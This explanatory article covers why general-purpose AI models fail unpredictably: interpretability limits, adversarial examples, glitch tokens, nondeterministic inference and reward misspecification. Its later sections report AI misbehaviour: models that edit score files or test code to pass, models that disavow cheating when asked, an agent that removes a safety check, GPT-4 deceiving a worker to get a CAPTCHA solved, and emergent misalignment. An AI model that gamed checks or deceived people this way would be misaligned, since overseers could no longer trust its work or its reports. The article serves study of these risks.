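# Unpredictable failures of general-purpose AI models and the accidents they cause in connected systems

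## What makes a general-purpose model a black box

A general-purpose AI model is trained on broad data, can do many different tasks, and can serve as the base for many applications. The best-known kind is the large language model, which takes in text and produces text. OpenAI's GPT-4 powered the chatbot ChatGPT and other companies' products, including a language-learning app and an assistant for blind people. Researchers often call such models black boxes because people can observe the inputs and outputs, but nobody can work out the reasons for a model's behaviour by looking at its inner workings. Developers therefore cannot fully predict what a model will do, and sometimes it does something that nobody intended. The result is usually just a bad answer when the model is used in a chat window, but it can be an accident when the output controls other software or a machine.

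*Governing General Purpose AI* (Maham and Küspert, 2023), a policy brief for the German think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, gave an early account of how unpredictable failures of general-purpose models cause accidents in connected systems. Its argument depends on the models being black boxes, so this section explains what that means, beginning with how a model is made.

### How training produces a model

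A language model consists of a very large collection of numbers, called weights, and a fixed procedure for combining them with an input. Programmers write the procedure, which is ordinary and fairly short code. The weights start out random, and training, not a programmer, sets them.

The first stage is pretraining. Developers collect an enormous amount of text and cut it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position in the text, the model receives the tokens so far and produces a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The training program then checks which token really came next, works out for each weight which small change would have made that token more probable, and adjusts all the weights slightly in that direction. In symbols, it looks for weights $\theta$ that make this sum small:

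$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $p_\theta$ is the probability the model assigned to it. The sum is small when the model assigns high probability to what people wrote. Programmers don't enter rules of grammar or facts such as the capital of France, but training leaves some trace of them in the weights if they help predict the next token.

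A model at this stage continues text. It does not yet behave like an assistant, and Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes how a second stage, post-training, teaches it to act as one. Part of this is tuning by feedback: people compare alternative answers, and training shifts the weights towards the kind they preferred. Another part is reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, such as repairing a program, a scoring procedure grades the attempt, and training makes the choices behind high-scoring attempts more likely. (A model can also come to score well without doing what the developers wanted the score to capture, which researchers call reward hacking.)

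No one writes down what the model will do at any point in this process. Developers do write down what it *should* do, as Anthropic does in the constitution of principles for its Claude models. Such a document states an aim and can be used in training, but the developer has to test the model to find out whether the trained weights match it.

### What is hidden and what is not

The phrase "black box" runs together three claims, and they are not equally true.

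The developer of a general-purpose model can look inside it. The weights are stored in files that the developer can copy and change, and the developer can record every intermediate value while the model runs. Anyone can do the same with an open-weight model such as Qwen 3.6 27B by downloading its roughly 27 billion weights. Customers who use a closed model over the internet cannot see its weights because the developer has made a commercial decision not to release them.

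Another claim, that people who look inside a model mostly cannot tell what its numbers mean, is largely true. Maham and Küspert contrast neural networks with regression trees, an older kind of model. A regression tree estimates, say, the price of a flat through a chain of yes-or-no questions about size and location, and a reader can follow each step. A neural network passes its input through many connected layers of arithmetic, and a single weight usually has no meaning a person could state.

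Nobody can derive from the weights how the model will behave on inputs that nobody has tried, and this is the limit that matters most for accidents. A developer can run the model on any particular input and see the output, but that tests only one input. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are $10^{100}$ possible prompts of only 20 tokens. Almost all of them are gibberish, but there are still far too many sensible ones to test.

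Engineers in other fields also face endless possible cases, and they cope by extrapolating. If a bridge holds a 40-tonne lorry, it will hold a 30-tonne one. Maham and Küspert argue that extrapolation does not work well enough for general-purpose models, because good behaviour in some instances is poor evidence about many related ones. Abilities can also go unnoticed. Models solved mathematical problems they had previously failed once somebody asked them to reason step by step. The weights had not changed, and inspecting them had not revealed the ability. Abilities are also hard to predict before a model exists. In 2021, professional forecasters expected 13% accuracy on one set of mathematical problems by mid-2022, and the actual figure was 50%.

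### What interpretability research can read

Interpretability is the study of what the numbers inside a model represent. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew et al., July 2026) presents a method for turning part of a model's internal state into a list of words, and the result is a good measure of where the field stands. Most of the experiments used Anthropic's Claude models, particularly Claude Sonnet 4.5.

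The method uses a feature of the transformer, the design behind current language models. For every token in the text, a transformer keeps a long list of numbers (a vector) that each layer reads and updates. At the first layer the vector encodes little more than the token itself. After the last layer, a fixed matrix converts it into scores for the next token. The layers in between do the actual work, and their vectors look like noise to a human reader. Gurnee and colleagues measured how a tiny change to a vector at some middle layer $\ell$ would alter the final vectors, at that position and at all later ones, and averaged the answer over a thousand prompts:

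$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \quad t' \geq t$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the vector at layer $\ell$ and position $t$. Multiplying a middle-layer vector by $J_\ell$ and then applying the model's own output step gives a ranked list of the words that the vector makes the model more likely to produce, now or later. This tool is called the Jacobian lens, and the patterns it picks out are called the J-space.

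Given the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model outputs 8, and the lists for its middle layers include "spider", although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. That alone is only a correlation, so the researchers replaced the "spider" pattern with the "ant" pattern and left everything else unchanged. The model's answer changed to 6. In another test, they replaced the "France" pattern with the "China" pattern, and the answers about capital, language, continent and currency all changed to match. These swaps are much better evidence than a plausible-looking readout because they show that later steps of the computation use the pattern.

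The lens has also picked up unintended behaviour. In an audit before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, testers asked the model to improve a system's performance score, and it edited the score file directly. Anthropic reports that "manipulation" appeared in the lens while the model wrote the false values. This is weak evidence for the lens's usefulness, because the edit was also visible in the transcript. A test on a model that researchers had deliberately trained to cheat on coding tasks provides stronger evidence. On ordinary coding requests, where nothing in the prompt suggested deceit, words such as "fake" and "secretly" ranked high in the lens at the start of the model's response, while a comparison model without this training showed essentially none of them. However, the researchers knew what kind of fault they had planted and counted words from a list fixed in advance, which an auditor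 looking for an unknown fault would not have.

The J-space accounts for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. Suppressing it reduced multi-step reasoning to almost nothing, but the model still wrote fluent text and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before. In another experiment, the researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. The model then answered "French" when asked to name the language, but still wrote good Spanish when asked to continue the passage. Well-practised behaviour can therefore run without passing through the part of the model that the lens reads.

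The lens has serious limits for anyone hoping to catch failures in advance. Gurnee and colleagues cannot predict whether an arbitrary computation will use the J-space, and they note that a bad behaviour that training has reinforced often enough might bypass it. The lens can identify only concepts that have a single-token name. Readouts from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise, and the researchers cannot make sense of some readouts even from the useful layers. They explicitly decline to claim that watching the J-space would be enough to monitor a model.

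Outside opinion of the work varies. *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall*, published in The Intrinsic Perspective, mainly disputes that the method tracks consciousness, which is not relevant here, but it also argues that experiments of this kind are very hard to control and that the paper will probably never go through peer review. Neel Nanda, who leads the language-model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, reproduced the core results on Qwen 3.6 27B. In the commentaries that Anthropic invited (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, 2026), he finds the evidence for some kind of internal working memory compelling and expects the lens to be useful for generating hypotheses during audits. He also expects it to miss things and raise many false alarms, and he adds that basically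 no existing interpretability technique reliably flags everything important.

Nanda notes that the lens finds variables, the concepts a model is currently storing, but reveals little about the algorithm that computes them. Researchers who know that "spider" is present on one prompt cannot predict from that what the model will do on a different prompt. In 2026, researchers can read some of what the numbers mean, which is progress since 2023, but they are still far from being able to derive the model's behaviour from them.

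### From failure to accident

Here, a failure is an output or action that differs from what the developer or user intended. An accident is unintended harm that a failure causes to people, property, data or services. Most failures never lead to accidents, because somebody notices the mistake or nothing depends on the output.

The system around the model determines whether something does depend on it. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin et al., 2024) defines a general-purpose AI *system* as one that includes at least one general-purpose model. ChatGPT, which combined a model with a content filter, is such a system, and so is a wearable device that uses a model to interpret its sensor signals. The paper defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. The same model, failing at the same rate, can therefore pose a tiny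 risk in one system and a large one in another.

A language model on its own only produces text, but tool calls let that text affect other systems. A tool call is model output that surrounding software executes as a command, such as a database query or a web request. If the model outputs `delete_file("draft_2.txt")`, for example, a program recognises the format, deletes the file and returns the result to the model as new input. An agent is a model run in a loop in which it chooses an action, carries it out through a tool, reads the result and chooses the next action. The harm a wrong command can do depends on what the surrounding software has permission to access.

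Ordinary software fails too, but the cause is in instructions that a person wrote and another person can read. Suppose an online shop offers free postage on orders of 50 euros or more, but charges postage to a customer who spends exactly 50 euros. A programmer repeats the order, steps through the code and finds a line with `total > 50` where it needs `total >= 50`. After adding the missing character, she can explain the fault and knows that the line will handle every order correctly. Debugging is often much messier than this, and some bugs in large systems take months to find.

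Now suppose that a model handles the shop's customer service and wrongly refuses one customer free postage. The developer can't trace the refusal to a faulty line of code. They can reword the model's instructions, add a filter or train the model further, and then test again. Further training also changes weights that the model uses for everything else. If the model passes the tests, the developer knows only that the fault is gone from the cases tested.

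### The 2023 account of accidents

Maham and Küspert argued that because developers can neither fully control nor fully understand these models, the models could fail unexpectedly and cause accidents if connected to real-world systems, whether during development, testing or deployment. An industrial robot whose vision relies on such a model could hurt a factory worker it fails to recognise. A failure in a model that helps to manage a power grid could cause a critical outage. Maham and Küspert expected the danger to grow as models become more widely integrated and more agentic, since a model that plans and acts for longer on its own leaves people fewer chances to step in.

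They named three sources of failure. The first is unusual input. Users had found "glitch tokens", odd strings that made ChatGPT give bizarre answers to questions it could normally handle. Researchers had also shown that almost invisible changes to a picture can make an image classifier mislabel it.

The second is reward misspecification, in which the model optimises exactly the goal it was given, but in a way nobody wanted. Their example is GenProg, a program for repairing buggy code, whose score depended on how closely its output matched a set of sample solutions. It deleted the sample files and output nothing, which counted as a perfect match. GenProg works by simulated evolution and is not a general-purpose model, so the example illustrates the error but doesn't show how often current models make it. They also describe a hypothetical medical dosing system that gives a surge of medication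 just before each measurement.

The last source is the pursuit of instrumental goals, which are goals that help with almost any other goal, such as acquiring resources or control. Maham and Küspert wrote that the evidence for this is limited to early experimental setups. They cited a test in which GPT-4 claimed to be a visually impaired person to get an online worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. The test shows that a model can produce a deceptive message during a task, but it is weak evidence for a tendency as general as power-seeking.

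They acknowledged that general-purpose models had not yet been deployed in critical large-scale settings, so readers had to extrapolate from incidents such as Microsoft's Bing chatbot telling a user "I will not harm you unless you harm me first". In July 2023, failures were well documented, but the large accidents they described were still a forecast. They expected deployment anyway because, if a model improves performance in most cases, competing companies or countries each have an incentive to install it before it is fully reliable and to cut back on human oversight.

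## Why similar inputs can give very different results

Extrapolation works for bridges because a slightly lighter lorry puts slightly less strain on them. Neural networks do not reliably behave this way. Two inputs that a person would treat as the same can produce quite different outputs, and sometimes even the same input does when entered twice. Researchers first studied the problem in image recognition, years before chatbots were widely used.

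### Adversarial examples and glitch tokens

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, worked with networks that label pictures. They took a picture that a network labelled correctly and searched for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong label. If $x$ is the list of pixel values, $f$ is the network and $l$ is the wrong label, they wanted the change $r$ that solves

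$$\min_r \|r\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r) = l$$

The search works like training in reverse, leaving the weights fixed and adjusting the pixels until the network makes the error. It worked on every picture the researchers tried. In one set of photographs, barely visible changes made AlexNet, a leading image-recognition network of the time, label every picture an ostrich. Researchers call such inputs adversarial examples.

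Random changes to an input cause far fewer errors than changes chosen to cause them. In tests on handwritten digits, with pixel values between 0 and 1, chosen changes of about 0.06 per pixel made two small networks misclassify every image. With random noise of 0.1 per pixel, both networks had an error rate of 0%. Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples sit in small "pockets" among the possible inputs, which random sampling almost never hits.

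Ian Goodfellow (one of the co-authors) and others later offered the explanation that networks respond to small changes in a nearly linear way. *Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations* (2022) lists this among the main explanations. Suppose a network's score for "ostrich" is a weighted sum of 150,000 pixel values, with all the weights about the same size $w$. If someone shifts every pixel by 0.01, a change too small to see, in whichever direction raises the score, the effects add up to $1{,}500w$. If the shifts are the same size but in random directions, the effects mostly cancel and the score typically changes by only about $4w$.

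Different networks share some of these faults. Digits altered to fool one of the two small networks also fooled the other 20% of the time in one direction and 7% in the other. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) showed that adding a single faint pattern to almost any photograph will usually change the label a network gives it, and that the same pattern also works on other networks. Theorists are still working on the cause, as in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026).

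Adversarial examples prove that a network can be right about one picture and wrong about a nearly identical one. But people find these pictures by searching for them, so the examples are weak evidence of how often such errors happen by accident.

Glitch tokens, which Maham and Küspert used as an example of unusual input, are closer to an ordinary accident. Rumbelow and Watkins (2023) reported in *SolidGoldMagikarp (plus, prompt generation)* that certain strings set off strange behaviour in GPT-2 and GPT-3, including insults. Willison (2023) collected similar cases for GPT-4 in *Examples of weird GPT-4 behavior for the string " davidjl"*. When told to repeat " davidjl", the model produced "jndl", "jspb" or "JDL" instead.

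The usual explanation is that developers choose the vocabulary's tokens from one collection of text, then train the model on a collection that may be different. *Fishing for Magikarp*, by Land and Bartolo, describes glitch tokens as tokens that are in the vocabulary but nearly or entirely absent from training. Training therefore hardly adjusts the numbers that represent such a token, and those numbers stay close to meaningless. The string " davidjl" probably comes from a Reddit user who posted more than 163,000 times in a forum devoted to counting. *SolidGoldMagikarp III glitch token archaeology* traces other glitch tokens to the code of an online shop.

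A glitch token can turn up in a username or a scraped web page without anyone intending harm. Such faults are relatively manageable because a vocabulary is a finite list. Land and Bartolo analyse the vocabulary and the weights to find suspicious tokens, then confirm them with prompts. No developer can check every combination of normal tokens this way.

### Harmless changes to ordinary questions

Newer models still change their answers when someone adds text that should make no difference. The best-known demonstration is *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM* (Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025), which automated the search for distracting additions to mathematics problems. GPT-4o proposed an addition, DeepSeek V3 tried to solve the altered problem, and a third model judged whether the answer was wrong. Starting from 1,618 problems that DeepSeek V3 could solve, the search found misleading versions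 of 574 within 20 attempts per problem. Of those, 114 also misled DeepSeek R1, a stronger model trained to reason step by step. However, when people checked these misleading versions by hand, only 60% still had the same meaning as the original problem.

The researchers then picked three additions that they could attach to any problem: advice to save at least 20% of one's earnings, the sentence "Interesting fact: cats sleep for most of their lives," and a question of the form "Could the answer possibly be around 175?" They tested these on 225 problems, running each problem six times with and without the additions. In the first version of the paper, from March 2025, R1's error rate rose from 1.5% to 4.5%. The error rate of a smaller model trained on R1's outputs rose to 8%, 2.83 times its normal rate.

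These headline figures are weaker evidence than they seem, because they count a problem as a failure if *any* of the three additions led to a wrong answer, which gave the model three chances to go wrong. If 1.5% is the chance of an error in a single attempt, three independent attempts at the unchanged problem would include at least one error $1 - 0.985^3 \approx 4.4\%$ of the time, almost exactly the reported figure. The results for single additions are more informative. The savings advice multiplied R1's error rate by 1.7 and the suggested answer multiplied it by 2.0, but the cat sentence had no effect (a factor of 1.0). According to the paper's abstract, however, the cat sentence more than doubled the errors. A suggested answer is also not really irrelevant text, since it could mislead a person too.

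*Compared to What?* (2026) sets out the general rule for experiments like this, which is that the effect of changing a prompt means little until researchers compare it with the effect of harmless rewording. The effect should probably also be larger than the variation from running the same prompt repeatedly.

Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026), in *The Illusion of Robustness*, come much closer to that standard. They put about 10,000 tokens of made-up words in front of questions from four standard test sets. The added text had no meaning at all, so it could neither help nor mislead in any ordinary sense. They asked each question 20 times without added text and 20 times with it, using ten different blocks of made-up words. For question $i$, let $\Delta_i$ be the change in the share of correct answers. They compared two averages over all $N$ questions:

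$$\Delta = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \Delta_i \qquad\qquad \mathcal{I} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i |\Delta_i|$$

If a model drops from 90% to 50% on one question and rises from 30% to 70% on another, $\Delta$ is zero while $\mathcal{I}$ is 40 points. Two batches of 20 answers will differ a little by chance, so the researchers estimated how large $\mathcal{I}$ would be if the added text had no effect, and subtracted that amount.

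GPT-5.5 looked almost perfectly robust on the first measure, since its average score changed by less than one point on every test set. Its results on individual questions changed more. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, $\mathcal{I}$ was 4.9 points, and the share of correct answers fell by an average of 12 points in the worst-affected tenth of questions. GPT-5.5 was still the steadiest of the models that ran without reasoning. Mistral Large 3's average GPQA score fell by 3 points, but its share of correct answers in the worst-affected tenth fell by an average of 53 points.

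The fragile questions differed from model to model, which makes failures harder to foresee. On one test set, the correlation between models was 0.00. Ambiguous wording did not help identify the fragile questions either. A model's own uncertainty helped a little, because results were more likely to change on questions that it sometimes got right and sometimes wrong, but it did not predict whether the change would be for better or worse.

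Zhang and colleagues ran the models with reasoning switched off or at its lowest setting. More reasoning partly reduced the problem, so their figures probably overstate it for users of reasoning models. But the effect also appeared with random web pages and with earlier, unrelated questions in the conversation, and agents accumulate plenty of text like that. The effect tended to grow with the length of the added text.

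Text that looks relevant can lower a model's accuracy more than made-up words do. Adding two irrelevant details to school mathematics problems in Bengali lowered the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 by about 20%, according to *BanglaMATH* (2025). Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, found that such details affect both the steps a model chooses and its arithmetic. Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, found that typos alone also lowered Claude Opus 4.5's performance on a general-knowledge test by roughly 2%.

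The design of the transformer is part of the reason. At each token, a mechanism called attention computes how much every earlier token should contribute to the result. No built-in rule discards irrelevant text first, so the model has to learn to give it little weight, and it does this imperfectly. *Lost in the Noise* (2026) reports that models gave distracting text much more attention when they answered wrongly than when they answered correctly. This is a correlation, and it could partly arise because models spread their attention more widely when they are already going wrong, but it fits the other results.

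### Different outputs from an identical input

So far the input has changed at least a little. A model can also give two different answers to exactly the same prompt, and the main reason is that developers usually want it to. A model produces a score $z_i$ for every token in its vocabulary, and the surrounding software turns the scores into probabilities and draws a token at random:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

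The temperature $T$ controls how much chance affects the choice of each token. If there are only two possible tokens and one scores 2 points higher, the software picks the higher-scoring one 88% of the time at $T=1$ and 98% of the time at $T=0.5$. At $T=0$, by convention, it always picks the token with the highest score. Each chosen token becomes part of the input for the next choice, so an early difference can change everything after it.

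Setting the temperature to zero ought to make the output identical every time. In practice it often doesn't, and Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which Horace He wrote in September 2025, explains why. Computers store most numbers with a limited count of significant digits and round off the rest. The result of an addition can therefore depend on its order, as these two lines of Python show:

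```
(0.1 + 1e20) - 1e20    # gives 0
0.1 + (1e20 - 1e20)    # gives 0.1
```

In the first line, 0.1 is so small next to $10^{20}$ that rounding removes it before the subtraction. In the second, the two huge numbers cancel first, so 0.1 remains. A language model adds very long lists of numbers to produce each token. The rounding errors are usually tiny, but they are enough to reverse the ranking of two tokens whose scores are nearly tied.

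He argues that the order of the calculations changes between runs because of other users' traffic. A server handles several users' requests together in a batch, and the fastest way to split up the long sums depends on how many requests the batch contains. A user who sends the same prompt at a busy moment and at a quiet one can therefore get two slightly different calculations. Many engineers had blamed the graphics chips that run the models, which do thousands of calculations in parallel and might finish them in a different order each time. But when he repeated one large multiplication 1,000 times on such a chip, the result was the same down to the last digit.

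He tested this by sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero. He got 80 different texts, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". After he replaced the routines for the long sums with versions that add in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 texts were identical.

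Both birthplaces are correct, so the experiment shows a difference in wording rather than an error. It doesn't measure how often rounding makes a right answer wrong. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that rounding can affect accuracy, particularly in reasoning models, where a small difference near the start can lead to a different chain of reasoning. Changing the number or version of the graphics chips can have the same effect as changing the batch size.

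### Mistakes that repeat and mistakes that vary

If the same question can produce different answers, it makes sense to ask whether a model's *mistakes* are the same each time. Statisticians separate the two possibilities with the formula

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Suppose the right answer to a question is 100. A model that always answers 110 has a bias of 10 and no variance. Another model answers 90 half the time and 110 the other half, so it is right on average, but every answer is off by 10. The average squared error is 100 for both models, but it comes entirely from bias in the first and entirely from variance in the second.

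Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, applied this idea to language models. They gave Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 models multiple-choice questions, programming tasks and questions about safety, usually running each at least 30 times. On multiple-choice questions, bias is the tendency to settle on one wrong option, and variance is the tendency to switch between options. On programming tasks, they recorded which automated checks each attempt passed. Their main measure is the share of total error that comes from variance.

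That share rose as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions, across all the tasks where the researchers could measure it. Models reason longer on harder questions, so difficulty might explain the whole pattern. To test this, the researchers compared attempts at the same question that used more reasoning than the median with those that used less. The longer attempts still had a substantially higher share of variance, although their accuracy was about the same.

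This does not prove that long reasoning causes erratic answers, since a model may reason for longer on attempts where it has already gone wrong. When the researchers raised the amount of reasoning the models were allowed, the variance share fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4, so long reasoning looks more like a warning sign than a cause.

Larger models made fewer errors overall, but the effect of size on the share of error due to variance was mixed. Within the Qwen3 family, larger models made more consistent mistakes on easy questions, but their mistakes on the hardest questions were as erratic as those of smaller models or more so. Hägele and colleagues call this last trend noisy. They conclude that failures of advanced models on complex tasks will probably look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. This extrapolates a long way from 2025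 models and tasks with clear right answers. The researchers also say that their tasks contained little reward misspecification, and that they expect bias to dominate as models improve in cases where developers do set the wrong goal.

Suppose an online shop uses a model to answer questions about postage, and the model wrongly refuses free postage on every order of exactly 50 euros. A single test order at that amount reveals the fault, and the developer can then predict every later refusal. But if nobody thinks to test 50 euros, every customer who spends that amount gets the wrong answer.

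Now suppose the model wrongly refuses one order in a thousand, with no pattern to the amounts. A developer who tests 20 orders will almost certainly see nothing wrong. She would need to test about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one wrong refusal. Once she knows the rate, she can work out that a shop with 10,000 such orders a day will wrongly refuse about ten of them, but she can't predict which ones.

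Variance and bias also have different remedies. Hägele and colleagues averaged several of o4-mini's answers to the same question and found that variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while bias did not change. Averaging therefore doesn't correct a mistake that the model makes every time. It is also of little use once the output is an action, such as deleting a database, although an agent can compare several drafts of a command before running one.

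### The case for deterministic inference

Engineers can remove the rounding differences in practice, but doing so does not remove the unpredictability. In He's speed test, the default software took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short texts, and the improved repeatable version took 42 seconds, before any serious effort to make it faster. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a widely used program for running language models, built the method into it.

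With repeatable runs, investigators could replay exactly what the model did before an accident, change one detail of the input, and find out whether the failure still happens. The programmer in the earlier example found the faulty line in her postage code this way. Developers could also trust that a prompt that passed a test will pass it again, as long as the model, software and hardware stay the same.

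But the guarantee covers only the exact inputs that somebody has already run. The image classifiers of 2013 gave the same label every time they received the same picture, but nobody could tell from this which nearly identical pictures they would label an ostrich. Exact inputs also seldom recur in real use. A customer-service model receives a new name, date and order history each time, and an agent's input includes whatever files and web pages it has opened. The results of Zhang and colleagues suggest that such surrounding text can change an answer even when it is irrelevant to the question.

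Repeatability doesn't make answers more accurate. If a model fails on a prompt once in a thousand runs, switching to repeatable inference at temperature zero will make it either always fail on that prompt or never fail on it. Its variance on the prompt is then zero, and any remaining error counts as bias. Across thousands of different prompts, the share of failures could be about the same as before. Repeatability also has a small drawback, because retrying often fixes an erratic mistake, but a repeatable model gives the same wrong answer on every retry.

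Cryptographers deliberately use functions that are both repeatable and unpredictable. A hash function always turns the same text into the same string of characters, but changing a single letter produces a string that nobody could have guessed without running the function. Language models are much less sensitive to small changes, and most small changes to a prompt do no harm, which is why testing the models is worthwhile.

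## Unintended behaviour from training and updates

Some failures occur consistently on ordinary inputs because training made them likely. In the terms of the last section, they are mostly bias. They usually arise because developers want something hard to measure, such as a proper repair or an honest answer, but training requires a numerical score. Developers therefore write a scoring procedure and hope that whatever scores well is also good.

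Let $V(y)$ be how good an output $y$ really is, and let $R(y)$ be its score. Reinforcement learning adjusts the weights $\theta$ to raise the average score:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_\theta}[R(y)]$$

Because $V$ does not appear in this expression, training improves the real quality of the outputs only where a higher $R$ goes with a higher $V$. If a worthless output has a high score, training makes it more likely. The fault in the score is called reward misspecification, and exploiting it is called reward hacking. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists several overlapping terms, including specification gaming and reward tampering.

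### GenProg and the deleted files

Maham and Küspert took their example of this error, GenProg, from *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of anecdotes by researchers who work with simulated evolution. The collection describes the case in more detail. GenProg makes many variants of a buggy program, runs and scores them, and breeds the next generation from the highest-scoring ones. In this experiment, the scores came from comparing each variant's output with text files that held the correct output.

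After several generations, many variants suddenly had perfect scores. The researchers read the code and found that these programs were still broken. One variant had deleted all the stored files when it ran, and the scoring function gave a perfect score when it had no file to compare with. The flaw could have been as simple as this:

```
def difference_from_target(output, target_file):
    if not exists(target_file):
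        return 0          # "no difference", so a perfect score
    return compare(output, read(target_file))
```

Random edits produced a program that happened to delete files, and selection would have favoured it even though nothing in this process understood the scoring function. The deletion also gave every other variant a perfect score, so from then on the scores could no longer be used to tell which programs worked.

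In another experiment, a repaired sorting program was scored on whether its output was in order. GenProg made the program always return an empty list, which counted as sorted. A human programmer would assume that a sorted list must contain the original numbers, so nobody had written that condition down. When researchers limited how much processor time a variant could use, GenProg produced programs that slept forever. The researchers eventually got working repairs by changing the scores or forbidding certain behaviour.

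The first correction to a scoring rule isn't always enough. Krcah, another contributor to the collection, wanted simulated creatures that jump, and scored them by the greatest height their centre of gravity reached. Some evolved into tall towers that stood still. He then scored them instead by how far the block that started lowest rose from the ground, and got creatures shaped like a pole with a heavy head, which toppled over and swung their foot into the air.

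Lehman and colleagues chose their 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions, partly for entertainment, so the collection isn't evidence of how often such errors happen. But it does show that competent researchers made them repeatedly and often discovered them only by looking at the behaviour, even though the scores had looked excellent.

### A drug pump that is right only when measured

The dosing system that Maham and Küspert describe comes from *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (Challen, Denny and colleagues, 2019). It gives heparin, a drug that slows blood clotting. A patient is at risk of clots if the dose is too low and can bleed if it is too high. The system receives a reward when a blood test shows that clotting time is under control, so it might learn to give a pulse of heparin just before each test.

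Suppose, for example, that the drug's level halves every hour, the safe range is 40 to 60 units, and a nurse takes a blood sample every six hours. The system would pass every test with a steady infusion that holds the level at 50, but it would also pass with a pulse that raises the level to 50 just before each sample. After each pulse, the level drops below 40 within about 20 minutes and is under 1 by the time of the next pulse, so the patient is in the safe range only about 5% of the time.

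Both strategies receive the same reward, so training doesn't favor the safe one. Sampling at random times would distinguish them, because the pulses would then pass only about one test in twenty.

Software had exploited a predictable schedule in much the same way before 2019, when Challen and colleagues called such problems merely theoretical in medicine. In one experiment that Lehman and colleagues describe, simulated agents had to learn which objects were food and which were poison. The researchers had always alternated food and poison, so the best networks ignored the objects almost completely and reversed whatever had happened last time. Presenting the objects in random order solved the problem.

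In a 1997 experiment, Feldt used simulated evolution to design software that brakes aircraft landing on a carrier, with a penalty for high forces on the aircraft and pilot. Designs with near-perfect scores appeared almost immediately. They braked so hard that they could have killed the pilot on a real carrier, but the number for the force became too large for the computer to store and rolled over to zero, so they avoided the penalty.

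### Reward hacking in language models

Developers of language models take rewards from people's preferences, from another model's judgement or, for mathematics and programming, from software that checks the result. Automatic checks seem hardest to fool, but they have the same weakness as GenProg's scores. Suppose the only test of an addition function is that 2 and 3 make 5. This function passes:

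```
def add(a, b):
    return 5
```

If the model also has permission to edit the test file, it can pass without writing a function at all.

Current models also exploit flaws in scoring outside training. METR, an organisation that tests the most capable models, gives them long technical tasks and scores the results automatically. According to METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), models from several developers exploited bugs in the scoring code or subverted the set-up to get impossibly high scores. Unlike GenProg's variants, these models could describe what the user wanted, and they disavowed cheating when asked. A developer therefore can't rule out reward hacking by asking a model whether it would cheat, and improving a model's understanding of instructions doesn't necessarily prevent it.

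A model that learns to cheat may also change in other ways. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) compared two copies of a model from OpenAI's o3-mini family trained on the same programming tasks. One copy was trained with a grader that did not detect changes to the tests, and by the end of training this copy cheated about 80% of the time. The other copy had a stricter grader and almost never cheated.

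The researchers first asked both copies 44 questions that might bring out malicious answers, and both scored 0%. They then tried three subtler tests:

- questions that the model could answer only with a tool it did not have, to see whether it would confidently state an answer anyway
- tasks in which it could do better by removing a safety check
- questions about events after its training data ended

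The copy that had learned to cheat did worse than the other on the first two tests but not on the third. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained the finished model further) on 6,000 invented examples of cheating on code. This version did worse on all three tests than one fine-tuned on honest examples.

The o3-mini comparison is good evidence that a weak grader can have side effects, because the two copies differed only in how strictly the grader checked their work. These effects are relevant to accidents because an agent that removes a safety check to finish faster can do damage even if its answers show no malice. A developer who had tested that agent with only the 44 questions would have approved it. But the scenarios were artificial, and Wang and colleagues call this part of their work an early study. Answering confidently without the necessary tool may also be another case of producing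 whatever a careless grader would accept, rather than a separate problem.

### Broad misbehaviour from narrow fine-tuning

The 44 questions came from a 2025 experiment in which Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with answers that contained security holes. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. The researchers named this effect emergent misalignment.

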